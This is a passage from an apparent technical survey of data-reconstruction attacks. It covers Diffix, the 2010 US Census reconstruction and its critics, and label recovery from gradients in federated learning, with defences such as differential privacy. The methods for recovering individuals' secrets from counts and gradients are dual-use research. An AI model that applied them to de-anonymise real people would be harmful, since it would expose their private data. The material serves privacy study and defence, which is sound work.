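The smallest singular value is a conservative measure because it covers every vector, including many that could not be the difference between two lists of bits. Subtracting the true secrets from a candidate gives a list *z* that contains 1 or −1 for each person the candidate gets wrong and 0 for everyone else. When every answer lies within *E* of the truth, an exhaustive search keeps the candidate only if no entry of *Az* exceeds 2*E* in absolute value.

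This suggests a direct test, which searches all the lists *z* with at least *n*/10 mistakes for the one whose largest change to any answer is smallest. The size of that change is the *partial discrepancy* of the matrix. If it exceeds 2*E*, every candidate with that many mistakes conflicts with at least one answer, so the attacker gets more than 90% of the secrets right. *Optimal Private Halfspace Counting via Discrepancy* (Muthukrishnan and Nikolov, 2012) introduced this way of analysing reconstruction, and *Reconstruction Attacks* (Ullman, 2017), a set of lecture slides, states it in much the same form. The search may take 2ⁿ steps, so the test shows whether the answers determine most of the secrets, but not whether an attacker could find them in a reasonable time.

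A closely related number, the *hereditary discrepancy*, nearly determines which queries a curator can answer privately. Suppose each person in a group is marked +1 or −1 so that the largest imbalance in any query is as small as possible. The hereditary discrepancy is that imbalance for the worst choice of group. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) gives the known limits. For fixed privacy settings and ignoring constants, the smallest error that allows differential privacy for *m* queries lies between the hereditary discrepancy divided by log *m* and the hereditary discrepancy times (log *m*)^1.5.

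### Histograms and running totals

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives histograms and threshold counts as two common families of queries that curators can answer privately with errors far below √*n*.

A histogram, such as a count of people with lupus in each five-year age band, puts each person in exactly one group. If a band contains 500 people, the attacker has one equation for 500 secrets. Even if every band contained just one person, so that exact counts would reveal everything, the smallest singular value would be only 1. The least-squares bound would be 4*nβ*², which guarantees nothing once errors reach ½. Each secret appears in only one answer, so the attacker can't average out the error.

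Protecting privacy takes little noise for the same reason. Changing one person's secret alters one count by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so a curator can make the whole histogram differentially private by adding noise with an average size of 1/*ε* to each count. Changing one person's data can then multiply the probability of any output by at most e^*ε*, so a smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee. For *ε* = 1, the noise in each count has an average size of 1, whether the database holds a thousand people or 100 million.

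A threshold count covers everyone up to some point in a fixed order, such as all patients aged 40 or under. The hospital's nightly lupus totals are threshold counts by date of registration, and subtracting one exact total from the next reveals whether each new patient has lupus. Errors of at most ½ can prevent this. Suppose the true secrets are 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The candidate 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is wrong about everybody, but its running totals never differ from the true ones by more than 1. If the curator always publishes the midpoint between the two totals, no published total is off by more than ½, and both candidates fit the published totals equally well.

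The *binary tree mechanism* uses this structure to achieve differential privacy. For eight people, it adds noise to the count for all eight, to the counts for people 1–4 and 5–8, to the counts for the four pairs, and to each person's own value. The total for the first seven people is then the sum of the noisy counts for people 1–4, people 5–6 and person 7. Each person affects only four of the noisy counts, and every running total is the sum of at most three. Both numbers grow only as the logarithm of *n*, so the error stays small.

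With *ε* = 1, the typical error of a running total is at most about 77 for 10,000 people, not much better than √*n* = 100. For 100 million people it is at most about 200, compared with a √*n* of 10,000. The largest error among all the running totals grows as (log *n*)², and Bairaktari and colleagues proved that no differentially private method can make it grow more slowly. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) proves the same limit and shows that the typical error must grow at least as fast as (log *n*)^1.5, which the binary tree mechanism also matches. Both of Harrison and Leeman's limits hold even for a weaker guarantee that allows a failure probability of up to 1/*n*.

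Other families of queries fall in between. Muthukrishnan and Nikolov studied queries that count the people on one side of a straight line across a map. Differential privacy requires error that grows as *n*^¼ for these queries. As the number of coordinates increases beyond two, the exponent rises towards ½, the value for arbitrary subsets.

### Five conditions for reconstruction

The least-squares theorem covers any release, gradients included, that meets five conditions:

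1. The attacker knows the coefficients. Otherwise there is no matrix *A* to solve with.
2. There are enough independent equations, meaning at least as many as there are secrets. Copies do not count: Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates*, show that repeating a query averages out its noise but does not reveal anything that the query could not already measure. Too few equations protect most people, though not necessarily everyone. Two lupus totals are far too few to determine 418 diagnoses, yet they reveal the newcomer's. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs some households from US census tables with certainty, even when many different sets of households fit the tables.
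3. No singular value is too small. The guarantee is strongest when the smallest one is close to √*m*, as it is for Dwork and Yekhanin's matrix.
4. The error per answer is below the threshold. For a matrix as good as theirs, the bound guarantees 90% of the secrets if no error exceeds √(*n*/40), which is about 16 for 10,000 people.
5. All the answers concern the same secrets. An attacker with 20,000 answers about one group of 10,000 people may be able to reconstruct it. If the same 20,000 answers are spread evenly over 100 such groups, there are only 200 equations for the 10,000 secrets in each.

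## Has the attack worked on real statistical releases?

Reconstruction has worked in at least two real cases: against Diffix, a commercial product that answers analysts' own queries, and against the tables that the US Census Bureau published from its 2010 census.

### Diffix and its noise

The startup Aircloak sold Diffix, a layer between analysts and a private database. Analysts could send unlimited counting queries in a restricted form of SQL, and Diffix returned slightly noisy counts. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the design as a series of responses to attacks. An analyst could average out fresh noise by repeating a query, so a repeated query gets the same noise. The analyst could still get fresh noise by rewording the query, so part of the noise depends only on which records the query selects.

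Another part of the noise grows with the number of conditions in a query, which makes Dinur and Nissim's attack harder. Each additional condition adds a layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because independent errors partly cancel, the total grows as the square root of the number of conditions. Selecting 400 people by listing them takes 400 conditions, so the answer is typically off by about 20. A random subset contains about half of the *n* people in the database, so listing its members produces noise of order √*n*, enough to defeat the efficient attack.

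Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, got round this by using a single condition in each query to select an irregular half of the records. In their test database, one such condition doubles each customer's number, raises the result to the power 0.7, and keeps the customer if the third digit after the decimal point is below 5. Customer 2744 gives 414.562… and is included, while customer 2745 gives 414.668… and is left out. The rule involves no chance, but the digits vary irregularly enough to replace random selection. Combining 25 prime multipliers, 14 powers, five digit positions and two tests on the digit gave Cohen and Nissim 3,500 queries. Each needed only two further conditions, one for a range of customer numbers and one for the secret.

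Cohen and Nissim ran the attack in a competition that Aircloak held from December 2017 to May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000. The database held 827 loans from a Czech bank, and the secret was whether a loan had a particular status. They attacked four ranges of customer numbers, containing 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, which is about half the square root of the number of loans in the smallest range and a third of it in the largest. A linear program recovered all 455 secrets.

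The attack relied on already knowing which customer numbers were in use. In a simulation with 100 possible numbers, 12 of them in use, the same method found 11 of the 12 and did not wrongly report any of the other 88.

Aircloak responded by forbidding mathematical functions on columns that nearly always identify one person, such as the customer number. In 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman defeated this fix on a database of taxi rides. They used the pickup latitude, which was recorded to six decimal places. Diffix did not treat this column as identifying, partly because many rows contained a zero. But among rides of three particular lengths, about 450 had a unique latitude, and arithmetic on the latitudes again selected irregular halves. The researchers correctly recovered whether the passenger paid by card or cash for more than 95% of the rides. By asking for the sum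 of one digit at a time, they also recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in full.

Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions as well. Both fixes restrict how an analyst may describe a subset, but neither limits the number of answers or makes them less accurate. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues warn that other ways of selecting irregular subsets may remain.

### How many queries the attack needs

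Cohen and Nissim used far more queries than they needed. In their simulations with 100 people and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. That is about 12 and 21 queries per person, whereas the guarantee in the 2007 proof can require thousands. Each linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop.

With 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 95% only when the standard deviation of the noise reached 7, not far below √100 = 10. The size of the database made little difference.

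The simulations also tested Dinur and Nissim's original linear program, which needs a limit on the error. Normally distributed noise has no limit, so Cohen and Nissim had to choose one. When they set it at three standard deviations, they expected about five of the 2,550 answers to exceed it, but the program found a solution in every trial. With a limit of 2.5 standard deviations, half of the runs with 1,850 queries failed. A looser limit makes the reconstruction less accurate, so the 2007 method suits this kind of noise better.

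### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

An attacker who can only read published tables cannot design queries. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy attacks, cites only one documented case in which linear reconstruction succeeded on real statistics that the publisher had chosen in advance. In that case, staff and contractors of the US Census Bureau attacked the Bureau's own tables as a test. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account.

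The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from that census. Many describe a single census block, which has about 50 residents on average and sometimes only one. The main protection was *swapping*, in which the Bureau exchanged the locations of some households before computing the statistics. It then published exact counts of the swapped records.

The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, with about 5 billion independent statistics, or 16 per person. They tried to recover every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In one Alabama block with 16 residents, for example, a table lists one man aged 67 to 69. A table restricted to White residents also lists one man of that age, so he is White, and another table shows that the block has no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knows his address, sex and age can work out his race and ethnicity from these tables.

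Reconstructing larger blocks requires a computer. The unknowns are the numbers of residents with each combination of 38 age groups, two sexes, 63 racial categories and two ethnicities, which makes 9,576 unknowns per block. Each published count is a sum of some of these unknowns, so the tables have a query matrix, though its rows are not random subsets. The tables supply only about 776 independent counts per block, far too few for least squares to determine the unknowns.

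The attack still works because counts of people are always whole numbers and never negative. When a published count is zero, every number that adds up to it must also be zero. In a block of 50 people, most counts are zero. In the Alabama block, the zero count for Hispanic residents eliminates half of the 9,576 types. To find whole numbers that fit all the tables, the team used an *integer program*, which is like a linear program but does not allow fractions.

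With age sorted into 38 groups, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the original, unswapped census records on all five attributes. The age groups are single years up to 21 and mostly ranges of two to five years after that. Only 46.6% matched on exact age, because the block tables seldom give an adult's exact age.

The 91.9% figure makes the attack look more impressive than it was, because the block tables state how many men and women are in each age group. Only race and ethnicity remained to be worked out, and most people share these with most of their neighbours. The census is also a weaker test of the theorem's tolerance for error than Diffix, since the published counts exactly matched the swapped records. But the census does show that ordinary tables about small groups can supply enough varied answers for an attack, even though none of them was designed for one.

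### Would guessing do as well?

Reconstructed records do not contain names. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* stresses that an attacker must still link each record to a person, and this second step has its own success rate.

Abowd and colleagues linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases from around 2010, which listed people's names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. Of 286.7 million commercial records, 166.1 million matched a reconstructed record on block, sex and age. An attacker would have attached the right race and ethnicity to the right person in 68.5 million of these matches, or 41.2%. Much of the failure came from the commercial data. Even with the original census records in place of the reconstruction, the success rate would have been only 49.4%. When the team instead used accurate names, addresses and ages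 from the census, the reconstruction's success rate rose to 77.9%.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that chance could explain most of the matches. Paul Francis, who helped design Diffix, describes their simulation in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). Ruggles and Van Riper created imaginary blocks from the national distributions of age, sex and block size, and guessed the residents' ages and sexes at random from the same distributions. They assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, because 78% of people belong to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block. On average, 41% of the guesses matched, compared with 45% for the Bureau's attack as Francis reports it. The tables would seem to reveal very little if guessing without them works almost as well.

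Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, reply that the simulation measures the wrong thing because it estimates how often a random block contains somebody of a given age and sex. If an attacker guesses that a block has ten women aged 50 and it has only one, the simulation counts all ten guesses as matches. A fair comparison would count one match, because each real person can match only one guess.

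An attacker could also guess without reconstruction, by taking sex and age group from the block tables and assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in the block. With the commercial data, this guess is right in 45.9% of attempts, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction. The national total of 68.5 million is therefore poor evidence that reconstruction harmed anyone.

Abowd and colleagues accept that the totals are similar, but argue that the totals hide the people most at risk. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is White is right for nine people, and an attacker could make that guess about any of the nine from their neighbours' answers alone. The same guess is always wrong for the Asian resident, so an attack that gets this person's race right must have drawn on the person's own census answers.

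The team therefore looked at people who differ from the majority in their block, who are the only resident of their sex and age group, and whose block has tables that only one set of records can fit. The success rates with the commercial data were:

| Source of race and ethnicity | Everyone | People most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
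| Random guess in proportion to the block's residents | 39.9% | 20.9% |
| The swapped records themselves | 48.5% | 96.4% |

About 3.4 million people fall into this group. With accurate outside data, the attacker links 2.4 million of them to a record, and about 2.3 million of those links (95.4%) are correct. The team identified the group from confidential answers, which an attacker would not have, so 95.4% is not the probability that any particular reconstructed minority record is correct. But the gap between 95.4% and 20.9% is far too large for chance to explain. The tables did expose many people who differ from their neighbours, as the Bureau's team says, although the critics are right about the national totals.

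The critics also point to the lack of known victims. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider using the decennial census to reveal an identified person's answers. This counts against claims that the old tables caused widespread harm, but it is weaker evidence that such an attack was impossible, since a successful attacker would have little reason to disclose it.

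### Many solutions that mostly agree

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each assigns different identities to the records. Muralidhar considers the claimed re-identifications highly suspect because the Bureau's team picked one reconstruction without proof that it was the only one or that most of the others agreed with it.

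Josep Domingo-Ferrer made a similar case with Muralidhar in 2023, and *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* applies it to machine learning. Researchers judge a reconstruction by comparing it with the true data, but a real attacker does not have that data and so has no objective way to tell a correct record from a plausible one. An image rebuilt from a gradient may look meaningful without ever having been in the training set. Domingo-Ferrer also argues that attackers who guess will favour common combinations of attributes, although unusual people have more to lose. He concludes that attacks look more dangerous in the literature than they are in practice, and that defences that greatly reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary.

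For the census, the number of solutions matters less than how much they differ. If 100 blocks each have two solutions, together they have 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, even though the two solutions for each block might differ on only a couple of residents.

Abowd and colleagues measured how much the solutions for each block, meaning the sets of records that fit the tables, could differ. They used an integer program to search for the two solutions that differ the most. In 70% of populated blocks, there is only one solution. These blocks tend to be small and hold 97 million people, or 31% of the population. Across the country, with age in groups, at most 20.1% of the records in any solution could differ from the true swapped records. When the team left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in blocks with only one solution fell to 83 million.

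The test uses only published tables, so an attacker can run it too. Domingo-Ferrer's objection therefore doesn't hold for the 97 million people, at least with respect to the swapped records. Nationally, 96.4% of those records match the originals, but only 74% do in blocks with fewer than ten residents. An attacker could be certain of having recovered a swapped record in such a block and still be wrong about who lives there.

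In the remaining blocks, an attacker can look for the records most likely to be right, act on those and ignore the rest. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, repeatedly ran a randomised reconstruction and ranked records by how often they appeared. In one of the easier tests, more than 90% of the top-ranked records were correct, even when the list was half as long as the number of distinct records in the data. A record can also rank highly because it describes a common kind of person, so the researchers compared their results with guesses based on the population of the surrounding area. Domingo-Ferrer, Muralidhar and Sánchez replied in 2023 that the ranking still fails to capture the risk of re-identification.

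### The ban on noise in US census products

The Bureau's findings led it to replace swapping with differentially private noise for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the share of reconstructed records that agreed with the originals fell from 91.9% to 36.6%. For the people most at risk, the attacker's success rate fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the rate expected from guessing at random in proportion to the block's makeup. Swapping half of all homes would have left that rate at 76.4%.

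In June 2026, the Census Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned such noise. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to prefer *coarsening*, which includes rounding counts and merging categories, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot simply return to its 2010 methods. The ban does not affect tables already published, including those from the 2020 census. The Bureau plans to release trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to complete the change for the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029.

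A department spokesperson said in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that the order would drastically reduce the data's detail, and that most people who draw electoral maps would probably find the resulting data unusable. In August, the Bureau indefinitely postponed the latest results of the annual survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the delay on the order. Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the results came out on 29 October.

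The order leaves the Bureau with fewer ways to prevent reconstruction. Johnson and Bowen say in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that it moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which relied on withholding figures. Abowd and colleagues found that the 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used to draw electoral districts. Even that would not have guaranteed protection against reconstruction, because readers can sometimes recover a withheld figure by subtracting the others from a total.

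Rounding keeps more of the tables and puts an error into each count, but the error may be small. Rounding to the nearest 5, for example, changes a count by at most 2. Whether the new tables can withstand reconstruction will depend on how many the Bureau publishes and how coarse they are.

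## When is a gradient exactly the kind of answer the theorem covers?

The least-squares theorem assumes the attacker knows how much each secret contributes to each answer. A server has this knowledge if it knows everything about each record except its *label*, the value the model learns to predict, such as whether a patient has lupus. The model predicts the label from the record's *features*, such as age and smoking habits. In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no labels, each number in the gradient is a weighted sum of the secret labels plus an amount that such a server can calculate.

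### Turning a gradient back into counts

Logistic regression has one weight per feature. For each record, it multiplies every feature by its weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and predicts that the label is 1 with probability *ζ* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, *s*. The gradient follows in three steps:

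1. The loss is −ln *ζ* if *s* = 1, and −ln(1 − *ζ*) if *s* = 0.
2. As *z* increases, *ζ* rises at the rate *ζ*(1 − *ζ*). The loss therefore changes at the rate *ζ* − 1 if *s* = 1 and *ζ* if *s* = 0, which is *ζ* − *s* either way.
3. As the weight of feature *j* increases, *z* changes at the rate *x*ⱼ, the record's value for that feature. The record therefore contributes (*ζ* − *s*)*x*ⱼ to the gradient's *j*th number.

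Let *X* be the table of features, with one row per record and one column per feature, and let *θ* be the list of weights. Adding up the records' contributions and reversing the sign gives

*X*ᵀ*s* − *X*ᵀ*ζ*(*θ*),

where *X*ᵀ is the same table turned on its side, with one row per feature. The server knows *X* and sent out *θ* itself, so it can compute the second term and add it back. This leaves *X*ᵀ*s*, a set of linear queries whose query matrix is *X*ᵀ.

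When a feature is a yes-or-no attribute, the query is an ordinary count. Suppose the clinic with four patients trains a logistic regression instead of publishing its table. Ann and Ben smoke, Ann and Cal are over 50, and Ann and Cal have lupus. All the weights start at zero, so the model gives everyone a probability of ½. The clinic sends the average gradient over its four patients, and the server multiplies each number by four and subtracts it from the sum of the predictions:

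| Feature | Average gradient | Sum of predictions | Recovered count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1 for everyone) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Smoker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Over 50 | −0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Smoker over 50 | −0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |

The recovered counts are the same four the clinic would have published, and they reveal everyone's diagnosis in the same way. Computers usually store gradients to about seven significant digits, so unless the clinic adds noise, the counts are almost exact and have less error than most published tables.

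Linear regression has the same query matrix. It predicts *z* itself and uses squared error as its loss, so the gradient is 2(*X*ᵀ*Xθ* − *X*ᵀ*s*). The server can again compute the part that does not involve *s*. Here the labels can be any numbers, such as incomes or blood pressures.

### Other losses and neural networks

The label does not enter every gradient as neatly as this. But if it can only be 0 or 1, the rewriting that Kasiviswanathan and colleagues used on counts of yes-or-no functions works here too. If a record contributes *g*(*s*), then

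*g*(*s*) = *g*(0) + *s*(*g*(1) − *g*(0)).

The two sides agree when *s* is 0 and when *s* is 1, however complicated *g* is. An attacker who knows the features and the model can compute *g*(0) and *g*(1). Then *g*(0) is a known amount to subtract, and *g*(1) − *g*(0) is the secret's coefficient in the query matrix.

For example, some classifiers use an exponential loss, e^(−*yθx*), where *y* is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. With *θ* = 0.5 and *x* = 2, a record contributes about −0.74 to the gradient if its label is positive and 5.44 if it is negative. If *s* is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, the contribution is 5.44 − 6.18*s*, even though the label appears in an exponent in the loss.

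The same is true of a neural network with millions of parameters. For each record, the server computes the gradient with each of the two possible labels, and the difference gives that record's column of the query matrix. If there are ten possible labels, the server can use a separate 0-or-1 unknown for each of nine labels, which multiplies the number of unknowns by nine.

In logistic regression the coefficients are the features, which stay the same throughout training, whereas a neural network's coefficients depend on its current parameters and so change from round to round.

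### Attacking a finished model

An attacker may not need to see any gradients at all. Training aims for the weights with the lowest loss, and at that point the gradient is zero. For a linear regression with a single feature, this means that the published weight *θ̂* satisfies

*x*₁*s*₁ + *x*₂*s*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*s*ₙ = *θ̂*(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ²).

Someone who knows the features can compute the right-hand side, so each published weight provides the answer to one linear query about the labels. Logistic regression gives a similar equation, with the sum of *xζ*(*θ̂*) on the right.

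Kasiviswanathan and colleagues turned this into a theorem about an analyst who has at least 2*n* features for *n* people and publishes a separate regression on each feature. They assume the features are independent and random, with mean zero and absolute values of at most 1. If the noise in each published weight is of smaller order than 1/√*n*, an attacker can recover all but a vanishing fraction of the labels.

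The threshold is 1/√*n* because the equation multiplies the published weight, and therefore its error, by a sum of up to *n* squares. With 10,000 people and 20,000 features that are randomly +1 or −1, an error of 0.0005 in each weight becomes an error of 5 in each equation. The attacker then gets at least 88% of the labels right, the same guarantee as for 20,000 random queries.

The attack also tolerates arbitrary errors in a small fixed fraction of the weights if it uses linear programming instead of least squares. A version for other smooth losses lowers the noise threshold in proportion to how fast the loss's gradient can change. This version also requires *g*(1) − *g*(0) to vary with the features. If this coefficient were the same for everyone, each equation would reveal only the total number of positive labels.

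Few datasets have twice as many features as people. Genetic studies can, because they may test hundreds of thousands of variants in a few thousand patients, but neighbouring variants are correlated, which violates the theorem's independence assumption. A single model fitted to *d* features gives only *d* equations when training ends, regardless of how many people are in the dataset.

### A thousand labels and twenty features

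Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression with 20 features on 1,000 patients and sends exact gradients to a server that already has the features. The server tries to recover the 1,000 labels.

If the hospital uses all its patients in every round, the first gradient gives the server 20 equations. In the second round, the weights and predictions change, but the server subtracts the predictions. The coefficients are still the patients' features, so the server gets the same 20 equations. After thousands of rounds, it still has 20 equations for 1,000 unknowns. With a neural network, later rounds could add new equations, but those from late in training, when the model barely changes, would nearly repeat earlier ones.

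Random batches change the result. Suppose the hospital draws 100 patients at random each round and the server knows which ones. Patients outside the batch have a coefficient of zero, so every new batch brings 20 new equations:

| Rounds | Equations | Patients never drawn, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 349 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.03 |

The server needs at least 50 rounds to have as many equations as unknowns. Even then, each patient has a 0.9⁵⁰ (about 0.5%) chance of never having been in a batch, so the gradients contain no information about roughly five of the labels. The query matrix would also be almost square, so its smallest singular value could be tiny. More rounds help with both problems.

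Many training programs instead shuffle the records and work through all of them before shuffling again. The ten batches in each pass add up to the full dataset, so 20 of the equations from every pass after the first are redundant. Five passes therefore give 920 independent equations instead of 1,000, and the server needs at least 54 rounds. If the hospital divided its patients into ten batches once and never reshuffled, the total would stay at 200.

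Smaller batches expose labels in fewer rounds. The gradient has 20 numbers whatever the batch size, so a batch of 20 gives as many equations as unknowns. In general, one round can determine every label in the batch when the gradient's length *d* is at least the batch size *b*, provided that the features give enough independent equations. Two patients with identical features would still be indistinguishable, and recording height in both inches and centimetres adds no independent equation.

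### Why equation counting can understate the danger

Least squares allows the labels to be any numbers. Because they are bits, an attacker can sometimes recover them from fewer equations than there are labels. Suppose the clinic releases three exact counts of lupus cases: one for Ann, Ben and Dee, one for Ann, Cal and Dee, and one for Ben, Cal and Dee. The three counts together include Dee three times and everyone else twice, so their sum is odd only if Dee has lupus. Subtracting Dee's label from each count then leaves three equations, which determine the labels of the other three patients.

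This is the coin-weighing problem, which asks how many weighings are needed to identify all the counterfeit coins in a set when each weighing gives the number of counterfeits in a chosen group. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) describes a construction that identifies the counterfeits among 1,000 coins with 252 weighings, and the number needed grows as 2*n*/log₂ *n*. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) gives a simple argument for a lower limit. A count among 1,000 people has 1,001 possible values, so it carries less than 10 bits of information. Determining 1,000 arbitrary bits therefore takes at least 101 counts, so 20 yes-or-no features are not enough.

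A sum can reveal more about the labels when the feature takes more distinct values. If one feature took the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on across the records, a single exact sum would reveal every label, because the binary digits of the sum would be the labels. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on the average log loss, a single number that many machine-learning competitions report. The attacker chooses predictions based on a different prime number for each record. In the paper's example with five records and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the attacker calculates 165 from the reported loss. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth labels are 1.

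Both tricks need more digits as the number of records grows, but real gradients have a limited number of digits. A gradient made of twenty 32-bit numbers has 640 bits, so it can take at most 2⁶⁴⁰ different values, while there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 binary labels. Many lists must therefore share the same gradient, so no attacker can always recover all the labels from one full-batch gradient.

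This limit gives less protection when fewer lists are possible. If the server knows that exactly ten of the 1,000 patients have the disease, only about 2⁷⁸ lists remain, and 640 bits could be enough to identify the right one. A batch of 100 has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of labels. With finely measured features, one round's 20 numbers may well fit only one of them, even though 20 equations are far too few for least squares.

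Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to find that list is infeasible, but an integer program like the one used on the census tables might find it in a reasonable time. So although solving the equations by ordinary linear algebra takes at least 50 rounds, the labels are not guaranteed to be safe before then.

### Partners with different columns about the same people

The server in these examples knows the features, knows who is in each batch, and receives the gradient of a single step. Usually none of this is true when phones train a keyboard model, because the features are the user's own words, the phone chooses its batches, and FedAvg combines several steps. In a federation of hospitals, a server could come closer to these conditions if it already had the patients' features from another source, such as insurance records.

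The closest match is *vertical federated learning*, in which organisations hold different information about the same people. A bank may know which customers repaid their loans, while an online shop knows what they bought. The two train a joint model to predict repayment, and the shop receives the gradient for the weights of its own features. The shop is the likely attacker. It knows its features and receives a new gradient at every step. In the usual protocols, it also knows which customers are in each batch, because the partners have to match their records.

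The predictions also depend on the bank's features, so the shop, unlike the server, doesn't know them and cannot subtract them. But it can treat each *residual*, the label minus the prediction, as the unknown. The prediction always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the residual is positive if the label is 1 and negative if it is 0.

Suppose a batch has two customers, with features (2, 1) and (1, 3) at the shop. After rescaling, the gradient gives the shop two equations:

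2*r*₁ + *r*₂ = 0.5

*r*₁ + 3*r*₂ = −0.5

The solution is *r*₁ = 0.4 and *r*₂ = −0.3, so the first customer repaid and the second did not.

Encryption does not prevent this. In *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator*, by Yang, Ren and colleagues at Baidu (2019), the label holder sends its residuals in an encrypted form that the partner can compute with but not read. The partner calculates an encrypted gradient, adds a random mask, and sends it back for decryption. Neither party sees anything it shouldn't during the exchange, but the partner ends up with its true gradient, which it needs for training and which contains the equations. Yang and colleagues wrote that a partner with at least as many features as there are records could solve for the residuals, but they considered the system safe if its operators check for such cases.

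Small batches make that check stricter. One of their test datasets has 70,000 images with 784 columns. A partner with half the columns gets at most 392 equations from each gradient, which is far too few to solve for 70,000 residuals but usually enough for a batch of 100. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Residue-based Label Protection Mechanisms in Vertical Logistic Regression* that it is common to have enough equations for a batch, because many companies have thousands of features and prefer small batches.

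More rounds help the shop much less than they helped the server. The residuals change whenever the model does, so each round brings new unknowns along with new equations. With 20 features and batches of 100 records, the shop has 20 equations for 100 residuals in the first round and is no better off in the fiftieth, unless the model changes so little that the old residuals are still nearly right. The shop benefits far more from having at least as many features as there are records in the batch than from having more rounds.

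Neural networks have a similar threshold. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) considered a partner whose network turns each record into a list of *M* numbers before a final layer. They proved that the partner can recover every label from that layer's gradient if the batch is no larger than the number of independent equations the gradient provides, which is at most *M*. In larger batches, many sets of residuals fit the gradient, but the partner needs only their signs, which may be the same across different solutions. In some of their experiments, an attack that searched for labels and predictions consistent with the gradient recovered over 90% of the labels. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes systems that give the partner a separate gradient for each record, from which it can often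 read the label directly.

The label holder can defend itself by hiding who is in the batch. In one defence by Tan and colleagues, the bank names more customers than it uses and sends an encrypted zero for each extra. The shop cannot tell these zeros from real residuals, so it has more unknowns to solve for than features. This did not reduce the model's accuracy in tests on public datasets. The defence is weaker than Tan and colleagues claim if most of the named customers are extras. They argue that the shop would have to try every possible batch, but a list that consists mostly of zeros can often be recovered from far fewer equations than it has entries, using a linear program much like the one in the 2007 reconstruction attack.

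Local training violates the remaining condition, that the client takes a single gradient step. After its first step, a FedAvg client computes the next gradient from a model that the server has not received and that already depends on the secret labels. In logistic regression, the predictions that the server would need to subtract also depend on those labels, so the net change is no longer a linear query. Linear regression is an exception because each step is linear in both the labels and the current weights. The net change therefore remains linear in the labels after any number of steps, and a server that has the features, batches and step size can still compute the query matrix.

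## Can one gradient reveal a batch when the records are entirely unknown?

A server that already has every patient's features only needs to find the labels. In most federations the server has neither features nor labels, because the whole record, such as a photograph or a message, is secret. A single gradient from a neural network can still reveal an entire batch exactly, and in some experiments the batch held more than 100 records.

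### A product of two unknowns

The first layer of a simple neural network consists of units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies every number in the record by a separate weight, sums the results, and adds a constant called its *bias*. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so each neuron has 3,072 weights and one bias.

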